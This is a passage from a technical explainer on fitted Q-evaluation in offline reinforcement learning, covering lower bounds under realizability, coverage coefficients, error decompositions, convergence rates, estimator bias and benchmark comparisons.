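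Jiang and Xie also describe a construction that puts no restriction on the dynamics. If the true environment is one of a finite set of candidates, one can start with any finite class and add the image of each function under each candidate's Bellman operator. Repeating this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon gives an approximately complete class. The class can become enormous, but the amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of its size, which grows only moderately. However, such a class has no convenient form for a regression program to search.

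### Can another algorithm manage with realizability alone?

FQE fails on the two-state example, even though the log contains everything needed to solve it. Minimising the one-step error directly gives w = 0, since the transitions are deterministic. LSTDQ, which solves for the fixed point without running the rounds, also gives w = 0. However, two lower bounds show that no method succeeds on every problem with a realizable class and good data.

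Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-function of every policy, not just the target policy, is linear in d known features. They also assume that the logged data cover all directions in feature space equally, which is the best possible coverage by that standard. Under these assumptions, least squares would need only a modest amount of data if the horizon were one step. But with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

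Their construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears as the starting state of a logged row. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' feature vectors for one of the two actions, divided by √(d/2). Because Q-functions are linear, the special state's value can be deduced from the ordinary states' values, and is √(d/2) times as large. The action used in that sum leads from each ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the value is multiplied by the same factor at every step back from the end.

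The only informative rewards in the log are coin flips of +1 or −1 at the last step. Their mean is either 0 or (d/2)^(−H/2), which amplification turns into a policy value of 0 or 1. Telling these cases apart requires enough flips to detect the difference in the mean. With d = 8 and H = 20, the problem has only two actions and 100 states, but the mean is either 0 or about one in a million, and the bound is on the order of 10^12 samples.

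FQE with linear functions and one regression per step, starting from the last step, is unbiased in this setting, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this growth. Either completeness holds, or the log's distribution is close enough to the target policy's that the total amplification over all steps stays small. The second condition is strict because their error bound multiplies one factor per step, and a factor of 1.1 at each of 50 steps already comes to 117.

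The log in this result covers the features but not the special states, which could explain the failure. Foster and colleagues rule out this explanation by requiring the log to cover every state and action that any policy can reach. The probability of a state-action pair under any policy is at most 16 times its share of the log. They again assume that F contains the Q-function of every policy, and here F has only two functions. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, must sometimes choose a policy that is far from the best. They state the theorem for learning a policy, but the construction extends to policy evaluation.

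In the construction, the first action is a choice between a safe option of known value and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of many intermediate states. Some intermediate states are reachable in this way and the others are not, but the log contains transitions from all of them and does not reveal which are which. A reachable state leads either to X, which pays 1 per step for ever, or to Y, which pays nothing. An unreachable state leads to Z or Y. The log does not include any transitions starting in Z, so Z's reward is unknown. The analyst has to tell two versions of this problem apart:

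| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of logged intermediate rows that lead to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the gamble at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

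The safe option is worth 3.04 in both versions, so the best choice depends on the version. The overall frequencies in the log are the same in both. The versions look different only when the same intermediate state appears more than once, since a state that has led to X must be reachable and a state that has led to Z can't be reachable. With a million intermediate states, a hundred rows will almost never contain the same one twice.

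All the intermediate states have the same value within a version, so two functions are enough for realizability. But applying version A's Bellman operator to version B's Q-function gives unreachable states three times the value of reachable ones. A complete class would have to contain functions that separate the two groups for every possible way of dividing the states, and the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of states.

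The difficulty comes from the extra data on unreachable states. If the log contained only reachable states, counting how often they led to X would immediately reveal the version. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. They also prove a similar result for logs generated by policies, where every logged state is reachable at some step. In that setting, the required number of samples grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

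The result depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic and coverage is the same, a method that minimises Bellman error needs only realizability, because the double-sampling problem disappears. In 2021, Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang found a method that needs only realizability even when transitions are random, but it requires much stronger coverage. No state and action can make any next state much more likely than it is in the log as a whole.

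These lower bounds concern the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, and many realizable problems are easier. But someone who can justify only realizability and ordinary coverage cannot claim a general accuracy guarantee for FQE or any other method.

### What whole trajectories add

Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to logs of separate transitions, but many real logs record whole episodes. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, show that having whole episodes can make up for a lack of completeness. They assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, that the log covers whatever any policy can reach, and that the analyst knows the behaviour policy.

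They explain why linear realizability does not guarantee completeness by starting with states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose that "up" earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, whereas "down" earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth another 0.5. With no discounting, both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so they can have the same feature, 1, and the later state can have the feature 0.5. A parameter of 1 then gives the correct Q-values. If the current estimate of the parameter is 2, however, the later state is valued at 1, and the Bellman operator gives 1 for up and 1.5 for down. A linear function of these features can't represent that result, because it must give both actions the same value.

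The remedy is to skip states where the choice of action barely matters. The regression target adds up the logged rewards along the episode until it reaches a state where the choice does matter, and uses a prediction there. If the method skips the right states, completeness holds for the modified Bellman operator, with a larger limit on the size of the parameters. The method needs whole trajectories because the rewards in each target come from consecutive steps of the same episode.

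Skipping means following the behaviour policy in those states, which changes the policy value by at most Hα, where H is the horizon and α is the largest difference between actions that counts as negligible. The analyst doesn't know which states to skip, so the algorithm considers many skipping rules. It keeps the rules that give consistent estimates, then selects the one where following the behaviour policy in the skipped states changes the predicted values least. It uses the behaviour policy's probabilities to make this comparison.

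The required number of trajectories is on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the coverage ratio and ε the permitted error. This is polynomial but large. With C = 2, H = 10, d = 5 and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula gives 4 × 10^10 trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to run the algorithm, because the set of candidate functions is not convex. For now, the result is about what information a log contains and is of little use to someone running FQE.

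The result also depends on both parts of the realizability assumption, that F is linear and that it contains every policy's Q-function. If F contains only the target policy's Q-function, the number of trajectories needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon, as Jia and colleagues proved in 2024. The same growth can occur if F contains every policy's Q-function but is not linear.

### Reweighting the regressions

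Van der Laan and Kallus propose weighting the rows in each regression while leaving the targets unchanged. In the two-state example, the rounds would have converged if more of the data had come from state 2, where the process spends its time. Their method achieves the same effect with the existing log by weighting its rows to match the target policy's discounted occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits counting less.

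The occupancy d_β is the distribution of states and actions that results from starting at the states in the log and following the target policy from there, with step t given weight (1 − β)β^t. The discount β need not equal γ. Each row's weight is the probability of its state and action under d_β, divided by their probability in the log.

The new weights make the errors shrink because a share β of d_β is the distribution reached by taking one step from d_β under the target policy. The rest of d_β comes from the starting states. After the step, the probability of any state and action is therefore at most 1/β times its probability under d_β, so the discounted prediction step multiplies the root-mean-square error under d_β by at most γ/√β. If F is convex, the weighted regression cannot increase the root-mean-square distance between two functions under d_β, so a whole round also multiplies the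 error by at most γ/√β. This factor is below 1 whenever β is above γ².

In the two-state example with γ = β = 0.95, the process starts in state 1 half the time and leaves it after one step. State 1 therefore has a share of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 in d_β, and state 2 has 0.975, so their rows get weights of 0.05 and 1.95. With p = 0.975, the multiplier falls from 1.14 to about 0.956, which is within the general bound of √0.95 ≈ 0.975. Fifty rounds now reduce the initial error to about 11% of its original size.

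Weighting can also help when F doesn't contain Q^π. With constant functions, ordinary FQE on the coin-flipping log estimated the value of the policy that always chooses go as 5, but the true value is 10. This policy never chooses stop, so stop rows get a weight of 0 and go rows a weight of 2. The fit then solves c = 1 + 0.9c, which gives c = 10. The constant 10 is still wrong for stop, whose true Q-value is 9, but the policy's value doesn't depend on the Q-value of stop.

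In general, the root-mean-square error of the weighted limit under d_β is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best approximation to Q^π in F. Only Q^π has to be close to the class, not the image of every function in it. But the factor is about 39 at γ = β = 0.95, so the guarantee can be weak even when the misfit is modest. Raising β brings γ/√β closer to γ, but the weights may then vary more and make the regression noisier.

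The main practical difficulty is estimating the weights. Van der Laan and Kallus do this with a separate series of fits, which needs its own function class. They show that errors in the weights affect the result only in combination with F's failure to represent T^π f. If F is complete, wrong weights cause no error that persists as the data grows. Ordinary FQE amounts to setting every weight to 1, so when F is not complete, its error from the mismatch remains however much data there is. If both classes are realizable and coverage is good, the weighted method converges to the right answer without completeness.

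This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the method requires more than they assume. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, the occupancy starts partly from unreachable states and continues to Z, where the log has no rows to reweight. Starting it from the true initial state would avoid Z, but the weights would then have to separate reachable states from unreachable ones, and the analyst doesn't know which are which. Minimax methods, which test candidate Q-functions against a second function class, likewise shift the richness requirement to that second class.

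The theory also requires F to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in F is also in F. Linear functions and many classes of smooth functions are convex in this sense, but ordinary neural networks of a fixed size are not. One can still use the weights when training a network, but the proof that the rounds converge no longer applies.

On small artificial problems built to show the mismatch, weighted FQE with exactly known weights stayed stable where ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged. Van der Laan and Kallus then estimated the weights from data in a version of CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task. Across 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each, weighting reduced the average absolute error in the policy value from 6.000 to 5.148, or 14.2%, and it helped on 44 of the logs. The estimated weights reduced the effective sample size by only about a quarter, so the two policies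 overlapped well in this test. Most of the error remained, so either the mismatch was not its main source or the estimated weights corrected only part of the mismatch.

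## How large is the error, and where does it come from?

An FQE estimate can be wrong for four reasons. Stopping after too few rounds leaves out later rewards. A finite log makes each regression noisy. The function class F may not contain T^π Q_{k−1}, the function that a regression is supposed to find. Poor coverage magnifies both regression errors, because the regressions keep errors small on the logged states and actions, while the policy value depends on the ones the target policy visits.

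### A bound with all four sources

Le and colleagues proved a bound in which each source has its own symbol. They state it for costs, but it reads the same for rewards between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after K rounds satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ [γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2)] × [√β (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) R/(1 − γ)^(1/2)],

where Ĵ(π) is the FQE estimate.

- The term with γ^(K/2) is the error from too few rounds.
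- ε is the error from finite data. It requires a number of rows on the order of (R⁴/ε²)[log(K/δ) + D log(R²/ε²) + log D], where D is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how rich F is. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data. Earlier analyses of related algorithms had 1/ε⁴ here, which would make it sixteen times.
- d is the inherent Bellman error, the worst misfit between F and the Bellman images of its members. Le and colleagues measure it over the states and actions of the target policy. Neither more data nor more rounds will reduce it.
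- β describes coverage. It multiplies both the misfit and the finite-data error.

β is a weighted average, over m, of the numbers β(m). Each β(m) is the largest ratio between the probability of a state and action after m steps and its probability in the log, over all states, actions and sequences of m policies, one per step. β is at least 1. In the one-state example, where the log comes from coin flips between go and stop, it is 2, because a policy can at most double the frequency of an action. In larger problems, β can be huge even if the log covers the target policy well, because some other policy may reach states and actions for which there are no data.

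The bound is also loose. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front is about 995. With R = 1, so that policy values lie between 0 and 100, a misfit of d = 0.001 adds about 2 to the bound even if β = 1. The rounds term takes 1,970 rounds to fall below 1, but after 459 rounds γ^K is already below 1% and the missing rewards can total at most 1.

The data requirement is worse, because keeping the error from finite data to 1 requires ε of about 0.001, which takes on the order of a million rows for each unit of pseudo-dimension. For networks with piecewise-linear activations, Le and colleagues cite an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension that grows as WL log W, with W weights and L layers. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, that bound is about two million, which means more than a trillion rows. The theorem is useful for seeing what the error depends on, but not as an error bar.

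### From Bellman errors to an error in the value

An exact expression for the error is also available, and it is easier to interpret. The Bellman error of a function f is f − T^π f, the difference between f and its image under the Bellman operator. Let J_f(π) = E[f(s₀, a₀)] be the policy value one would report if f were the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie relate the error of J_f(π) to the Bellman errors of f by following the target policy from its initial states. First write J_f(π) as a sum over steps:

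E[f(s₀, a₀)] = Σ_t γ^t E[f(s_t, a_t) − γf(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})].

The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so only f(s₀, a₀) remains. Subtracting J(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[r_t] gives

J_f(π) − J(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[f(s_t, a_t) − r_t − γf(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})].

Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of r_t + γf(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) is (T^π f)(s_t, a_t). Each term is therefore γ^t times the average Bellman error at step t. The target policy's discounted occupancy d^π gives step t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t, so

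J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]/(1 − γ).

Dividing by 1 − γ makes small errors large. At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 0.1 shifts the policy value by 10, because an error of 0.1 per step has the same effect as a mistake of 0.1 in every reward, and the discounted weights of the steps add up to 100.

Bellman errors of opposite sign cancel because the expression contains no squares or absolute values. If f has a Bellman error of +0.1 on half the discounted visits and −0.1 on the other half, the estimated policy value is exactly right, even though f is not the true Q-function.

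The average is also taken over the target policy's visits, not over the log. Suppose the target policy always chooses go, γ = 0.9, f(go) = 10 and f(stop) = 1,000. The Bellman error is 0 at go and 991 at stop, but the reported value of 10 is correct because the policy never chooses stop. Now suppose f is 5 everywhere, which is the function FQE finds on the coin-flipping log if F contains only constants. Its Bellman error is −0.5 at go and +0.5 at stop. These errors average to zero over the log, but the target policy only chooses go, so the average over its visits is −0.5. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives −5, which is the estimate of 5 minus the true value of 10.

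### The step-by-step version for FQE

FQE needs a different version of this identity, because each Q_k only has to match T^π Q_{k−1}, and not its own Bellman image. Jiang and Xie apply the same telescoping argument across the rounds, with Q_k as the Q-function of a problem with k steps left. If J_K(π) is the expected discounted reward from the first K steps, and Q₀ = 0, the result is

Ĵ(π) − J_K(π) = Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} γ^t E_t[Q_{K−t} − T^π Q_{K−t−1}],

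where E_t is the average over the states and actions of the target policy at step t. The last regression matters where the policy starts, the one before it matters one step later, and so on back to the first regression, whose error has a weight of only γ^(K−1).

The gap between J_K(π) and J(π) is the reward after step K, which is at most γ^K R/(1 − γ). The error of each regression splits into two parts:

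Q_k − T^π Q_{k−1} = (Q_k − Q̄_k) + (Q̄_k − T^π Q_{k−1}),

where Q̄_k is the function that the same regression would have found with unlimited data. The first part is the error from finite data, and the second is the misfit of the function class.

Suppose we again evaluate the always-go policy with constant functions, γ = 0.9 and ten rounds, and that by chance 520 of the 1,000 rows in the coin-flipping log are go. Each round then fits 0.52 + 0.9c, where c is the previous constant. With unlimited data it would fit 0.5 + 0.9c, and the correct value for go is 1 + 0.9c. Each regression is therefore off by −0.5 from misfit and +0.02 from sampling. The discounted weights on the ten rounds' errors add up to 6.51.

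| Source | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Only ten rounds | −3.49 |
| Only constant functions | −3.26 |
| 520 go rows instead of 500 | +0.13 |
| Total | −6.61 |

The estimate is 3.39, which is 6.61 below the true value of 10. Coverage has no separate row in the table because it affects the error through the sources in the other rows. For example, if the behaviour policy had chosen *go* 90% of the time, the misfit at *go* would have been −0.1 per round and would have contributed −0.65 to the error.

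The decomposition also applies when the analyst has to estimate the reward before running FQE, but the error in that estimate adds a term. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which uses FQE to recover the rewards behind observed behaviour, gives such a bound, with separate terms for the rounds, the regressions and a separately fitted quantity used in the targets.

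### Three measures of coverage

In practice, an analyst can bound the squared error on the log, but needs the average error on the target policy's visits. A coverage coefficient C converts one into the other:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C × (root-mean-square Bellman error on the log)/(1 − γ).

Suppose go makes up only 10% of the rows and F again contains only constants. FQE converges to 1, with a Bellman error of −0.9 at go and +0.1 at stop. The root-mean-square error on the log is only 0.3, but the target policy always chooses go, where the error is 0.9 in size, so the estimate is too low by 9. The target policy chooses go ten times as often as the log does, so we can take C = 10, and the bound on the estimate's error is 9.5.

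Jiang and Xie describe several definitions of C, each tighter than the one before:

1. **The largest density ratio.** This is the maximum of d^π(s, a)/d_D(s, a) over all states and actions, where d_D is the distribution of the log. It ignores the function class, and it is infinite if the target policy ever does something that the log does not contain.
2. **The ratio of squared Bellman errors.** For each f in F, divide the mean squared Bellman error under d^π by the mean squared Bellman error on the log, and take the largest result. States and actions that no function in F can tell apart may now stand in for each other.
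3. **The mean-feature quantity.** This applies to linear functions of features φ(s, a) when F is Bellman complete. It is φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, where φ̄ is the average feature vector under d^π and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log. It bounds the squared average Bellman error under d^π, divided by the mean squared error on the log, so it keeps the cancellation that the second definition loses.

These can differ greatly. In one example, there is a single state, the action is a dose, and the expected reward is linear in the dose. Half the logged doses are 4 mg and half are 6 mg. The target policy gives 2 mg or 8 mg with equal probability, and the features are a constant and the dose.

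| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | Infinite |
| Ratio of squared Bellman errors | 9 |
| Mean-feature quantity | 1 |

The density ratio is infinite because the log contains neither 2 mg nor 8 mg. The squared ratio is finite because two logged doses are enough to fit a line. It is 9 because the new doses are three times as far from the 5 mg average as the logged doses, so an error in the slope has three times the effect on the prediction, or nine times when squared. The mean-feature quantity is 1, the lowest possible value when the features include a constant, because both policies give 5 mg on average. If the fitted slope is too steep, the prediction is too high at 8 mg and too low at 2 mg by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the estimated policy value.

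The low number depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. If 8 mg were toxic, the estimate would be badly wrong, but the coefficient would still be 1 and the log would contain no sign of the error. A low mean-feature quantity also supports only the estimate of the policy's value. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate Q-values for individual states and actions require coverage in the squared sense.

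The usual analysis of FQE also requires the log to cover the target policy's visits at each step separately, not only their discounted average. Suppose a process starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 for good after one step. At γ = 0.99, state 1 has 1% of the discounted occupancy. If state 1 also makes up 1% of the logged rows, the overall density ratio is 1. But at the first step the process is certainly in state 1, so the ratio there is 100.

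Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, call the mean-feature quantity the tightest known coefficient for estimating a policy value, but note that it relies on completeness. They derive a replacement for LSTDQ, the equation that linear FQE solves if its rounds converge, under the weaker assumption that the true Q-function is linear:

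C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀.

Here φ₀ is the average feature vector at the target policy's first step, and A is the average over the log of φ(s, a)[φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′)]ᵀ, with a′ drawn from the target policy. Earlier work often used the reciprocal of A's smallest singular value. That quantity changes when all the features are multiplied by a constant, and it doesn't depend on where the target policy starts. The new coefficient avoids both problems and equals the mean-feature quantity when completeness holds.

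The coefficients can differ widely in the two-state example that makes FQE diverge, where the features are 1 and 2 and half the rows start in each state. For a policy that starts in state 1, the mean-feature quantity is 1.35 at γ = 0.84, which suggests good coverage. But A is then 2.5 − 3γ = −0.02, so close to zero that small errors in the data greatly change the solution, and C_φ is 160. At γ = 0.95, C_φ is only 0.05 but the FQE rounds diverge, so a low coefficient for LSTDQ does not guarantee that the rounds converge.

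### How fast the error falls with more data

The sharpest results are for linear functions with Bellman completeness. Duan and Wang show that with N logged transitions, rewards between 0 and 1, and H steps, the error of FQE is on the order of

H² √(C/N),

where C is a version of the mean-feature quantity that gives more weight to early steps. Further terms shrink as 1/N, and the result holds once N exceeds the order of dH³, with d features. In the discounted setting, 1/(1 − γ)² takes the place of H². At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, and leaving out constants, an error of 1 on the scale from 0 to 100 takes about 10⁸ transitions.

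One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the accumulation of Bellman errors. The other comes from the noise in the regression targets, which can be as large as the range of possible values. If all the likely next states have similar values, the targets are much less noisy and the actual error is smaller.

Duan and Wang also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. Their result covers any problem in which the behaviour policy can move from every state to both high-value and low-value states. For any estimator and a large enough log, there is a nearly identical problem where, with probability at least 1/6, the estimator's error is at least a constant times the same expression. The two bounds nearly match, but their constants differ.

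They illustrate the role of C with two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. The process always stays in the state where it starts. Under the target policy's actions, the states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the logged actions, they have features (z, 1 − z) and (1 − z, z). If the target policy starts in the state with reward 1, the mean-feature quantity is 1 + 1/(2z − 1)², which is 5 at z = 0.75 and 101 at z = 0.55. At z = 0.5, the two states have identical features in the log, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

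*A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) extends the analysis from linear functions of a fixed set of features to smooth Q-functions of unknown form, approximated by splines or wavelets whose number grows with the log. The paper lets the dynamics change from step to step, so FQE fits a separate function for each step, using one row from each of n episodes. Completeness is a milder assumption here than with fixed features, because applying the Bellman operator to any bounded function gives a smooth one if the transition probabilities and expected rewards vary smoothly with the current state.

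With a fixed horizon, the error in the policy value can fall as 1/√n even though the error in the Q-functions falls more slowly. This happens when the smoothness of the Q-functions, roughly the number of derivatives they have, exceeds the number of state dimensions. With smoothness 4 and six dimensions, the bound falls only as n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data instead of four. If the density ratios between the two policies are as smooth as the Q-functions, smoothness above half the number of dimensions is enough for the 1/√n rate.

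The dependence on the horizon H improves in the same way. Wang and colleagues obtain a rate of H^1.5/√n for linear functions and for sufficiently smooth ones, where the approach of Duan and Wang would give H²/√n in this setting. If the same features can represent the density ratios, the rate improves to H/√n, which matches the best known rate for the tabular case. FQE gets this benefit without estimating the ratios. At H = 100, going from H² to H reduces the data needed for a given error by a factor of 10,000, if the constants are equal and the leading term dominates. When the horizon is long relative to the number of episodes, however, other terms that grow as H³ dominate.

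Wang and colleagues found that the error grew roughly linearly with the horizon in a simulation with a one-dimensional state, two actions, 200 to 2,000 episodes and horizons of 20 to 200 steps. The plotted target policy was identical to the behaviour policy, so the simulation tested the effect of the horizon but not of coverage. Their theory assumes that the log covers every state and action with a density bounded away from zero, which few real logs would satisfy.

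*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses FQE with convolutional networks of suitably chosen size. Wang and colleagues' comparison gives the resulting rate as H² n^(−α/(2α+d)), where α measures smoothness and d is now the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of coordinates needed to describe the states and actions that occur. An earlier bound for ordinary feed-forward networks (Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2021) has the exponent −α/(2α + 2D), where D is the number of values recorded for each state-action pair.

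This makes a great difference for images. In the simulated car task of Le and colleagues, each state has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 pixel values. With α = 2, halving the earlier bound would take 2^27,650 times as much data. If ten coordinates are enough to describe the car and the nearby track, halving the bound of Ji and colleagues takes 128 times as much data. Their bound still shrinks far more slowly than 1/√n. Wang and colleagues' faster rates apply to splines and wavelets, not to neural networks.

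### Does FQE err in a particular direction?

Fitted Q-iteration and the related method Q-learning tend to overestimate, because their targets take a maximum over actions, and the highest of several noisy predictions is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each prediction is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher of the two averages 0.5. FQE takes no maximum, so its target in the same example averages 0.

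This removes one cause of upward bias, but FQE is still biased. Duan and Wang split the error of linear FQE into a leading part that averages to zero, a smaller part that does not, and a part from any penalty on large weights. The second part arises because FQE multiplies the same estimated transitions together over many steps. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per visit and each episode continues with probability ½. At γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. FQE replaces ½ with the observed frequency p̂ and converges to 1/(1 − 0.9p̂), which rises more when p̂ is too high than it falls when p̂ is too low by the same amount. With 100 rows, the estimate is too high by about 0.012 on average, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the reward is −1, the estimate is too low by the same amount on average.

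Errors from the function class are often larger and can also make the estimate too high or too low. With constant functions, FQE estimates every policy's value as 5 on the coin-flipping log, which is 5 too low for the policy that always goes and 5 too high for the policy that always stops. These estimates can't be used to rank policies, and someone who checked only the first policy might conclude that FQE was pessimistic.

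Actions missing from the log create the same uncertainty. Suppose the log contains only doses of 4 mg and 6 mg, with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, and the target policy always gives 8 mg. A linear fit predicts a reward of 0.8, which gives a value of 8 at γ = 0.9. If the true reward at 8 mg is 0.2 because the dose is toxic, the policy is worth 2 and the estimate is 6 too high. If the true reward is 1, the policy is worth 10 and the estimate is 2 too low. The log is the same in both cases. Every round uses the extrapolated prediction in its targets, so an error of 0.6 in the predicted reward becomes an error of 6 in the policy value.

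If a policy was chosen without reference to its estimate, there is no general correction to add to or subtract from that estimate. But an upward bias returns when someone estimates several policies on the same log and picks the one with the highest estimate.

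## How accurate is it with neural networks, and how can a run be checked?

The error bounds for neural networks are too loose for an analyst to judge how far off an estimate is, so researchers measure FQE's accuracy in simulators. They run FQE on a log, then run the target policy many times and compare its average return with the estimate.

Estimates can rank policies correctly while being far from their true values, or be close to the true values and rank the policies wrongly. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 20 and 30. Estimates of 110, 120 and 130 are all wrong by 100 but put the policies in the right order. Estimates of 21, 20 and 19 are wrong by only 7.3 on average but reverse the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. Regret@k measures how far the best of the k policies with the highest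 estimates falls short of the best policy in the whole set, using their true values.

A good ranking of policies is enough for someone who can test the top few before choosing. But *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that people deploying a policy may need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger.

### How close is the estimated value?

Le and colleagues tested FQE separately from their learning method and reported that it beat other popular estimators, especially on a high-dimensional problem. Voloshin and colleagues found more mixed results in a larger comparison. They calculated each true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The environments ranged from small graphs with 4-step episodes to Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000-step episodes and image inputs.

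FQE was the best direct method when data were scarce. It also did well on an image-based version of Mountain Car, a simple driving task, where the model-based method was much worse. FQE came within 10% of the best estimator in 23.7% of conditions, but in some of those the best estimator was itself poor. In Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns, which ignores the target policy. On a graph problem with a partly hidden state, the hybrids that correct a direct method with importance weights were much more accurate than direct methods alone.

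Differences between the policies could matter even more than the length of the episodes. Voloshin and colleagues started with a short problem and similar policies. They found that longer episodes made the estimates about ten times less accurate, and a comparable increase in the mismatch between the policies made them about a hundred times less accurate.

In 2021, Yutian Chen and colleagues compared FQE with instrumental-variable methods. Economists use these methods when a regression's inputs are correlated with its noise, which also happens when one minimises the one-step error directly. Some of them closely matched the best existing evaluation methods, although they weren't designed for policy evaluation.

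More recently, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, used FQE as a baseline for a new method called Mixed-AC. Their method looks for a value function whose Bellman errors average to zero when multiplied by a set of test functions, also called critics. It can combine errors over one step and two steps. They tried it on a simulated process with five state variables, a version with a partly hidden state, and four tasks for a simulated robot arm. The logs had 2,030 rows in the first two environments and 5,015 in the others, with γ = 0.9 throughout. This table gives the mean squared error of the estimated values of individual starting states, averaged over 100 repetitions:

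| Environment | FQE | Kernel method | Mixed-AC, one-step errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Partly hidden state | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Opening a door | 0.695 | 1.221 | 0.084 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.089 | 2.630 | 0.059 |
| Pressing a button | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.003 |
| Turning a faucet | 1.957 | 8.177 | 0.144 |

FQE was clearly best on the simple process, but Mixed-AC had a lower error than FQE in the other five environments. On the faucet task, the typical error was about 1.4 for FQE and 0.4 for Mixed-AC.

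The comparison may put FQE at a disadvantage. Biswas and colleagues fitted FQE on only about half the log, because Mixed-AC needed the other half to construct its test functions. Someone using FQE alone could fit it on the whole log. The tuning grid had 24 combinations of settings for FQE and 2,520 for Mixed-AC. The best FQE setting used the widest network available in five of the six environments, and the most gradient steps per round in five, so a larger grid might have reduced its error. No FQE run took more than 2,500 gradient steps in total, whereas Paine and colleagues used 250,000, though on different tasks.

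However, Biswas and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using the true error in five pilot runs, which an analyst with only a log couldn't measure. They also left FQE out of their comparison of estimates of the policy's overall value, an average in which errors at different starting states can partly cancel.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) provides shared logs and target policies for such tests. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the target policies come from learning algorithms chosen to produce policies unlike the behaviour policies, with several snapshots saved during training. The six baseline methods are FQE, a model-based method, importance sampling, a doubly robust hybrid and two methods that estimate density ratios.

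van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, used the benchmark's target policies. They took four simulated robots, five logs of different quality for each and eleven target policies, which makes 220 cases. In each case they ran FQE with 60 combinations of network architecture, learning rate and training length, and then used held-out data to choose one of the 60 resulting Q-functions. Even with the better selection rules, the average absolute error in the policy value was about 0.6 times the gap between the best and worst target policies for that robot.

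This error is large, since a guess halfway between the highest and lowest policy values would never be off by more than 0.5 on this scale. A few diverging runs can't explain it, because the root-mean-square error over starting states was only about 0.7, and extreme outliers would have pushed that far above the average. The estimates could still rank the policies well, for example if they were all too low by a similar amount.

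### How good is the ranking?

Paine and colleagues tested whether FQE could replace trial runs when choosing between policies trained with different settings. For each task they trained 256 policies, estimated each one's value with FQE from the log used for training, and ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value. The tasks included simple simulated bodies, a robot arm that sensed its surroundings through two cameras, and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom and its own camera.

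The policies came from three learning algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. Critic-regularised regression also imitates them, but gives more weight to actions with a high estimated value. D4PG chooses the action that has the highest value under its Q-function, with no constraint to stay close to the logged actions.

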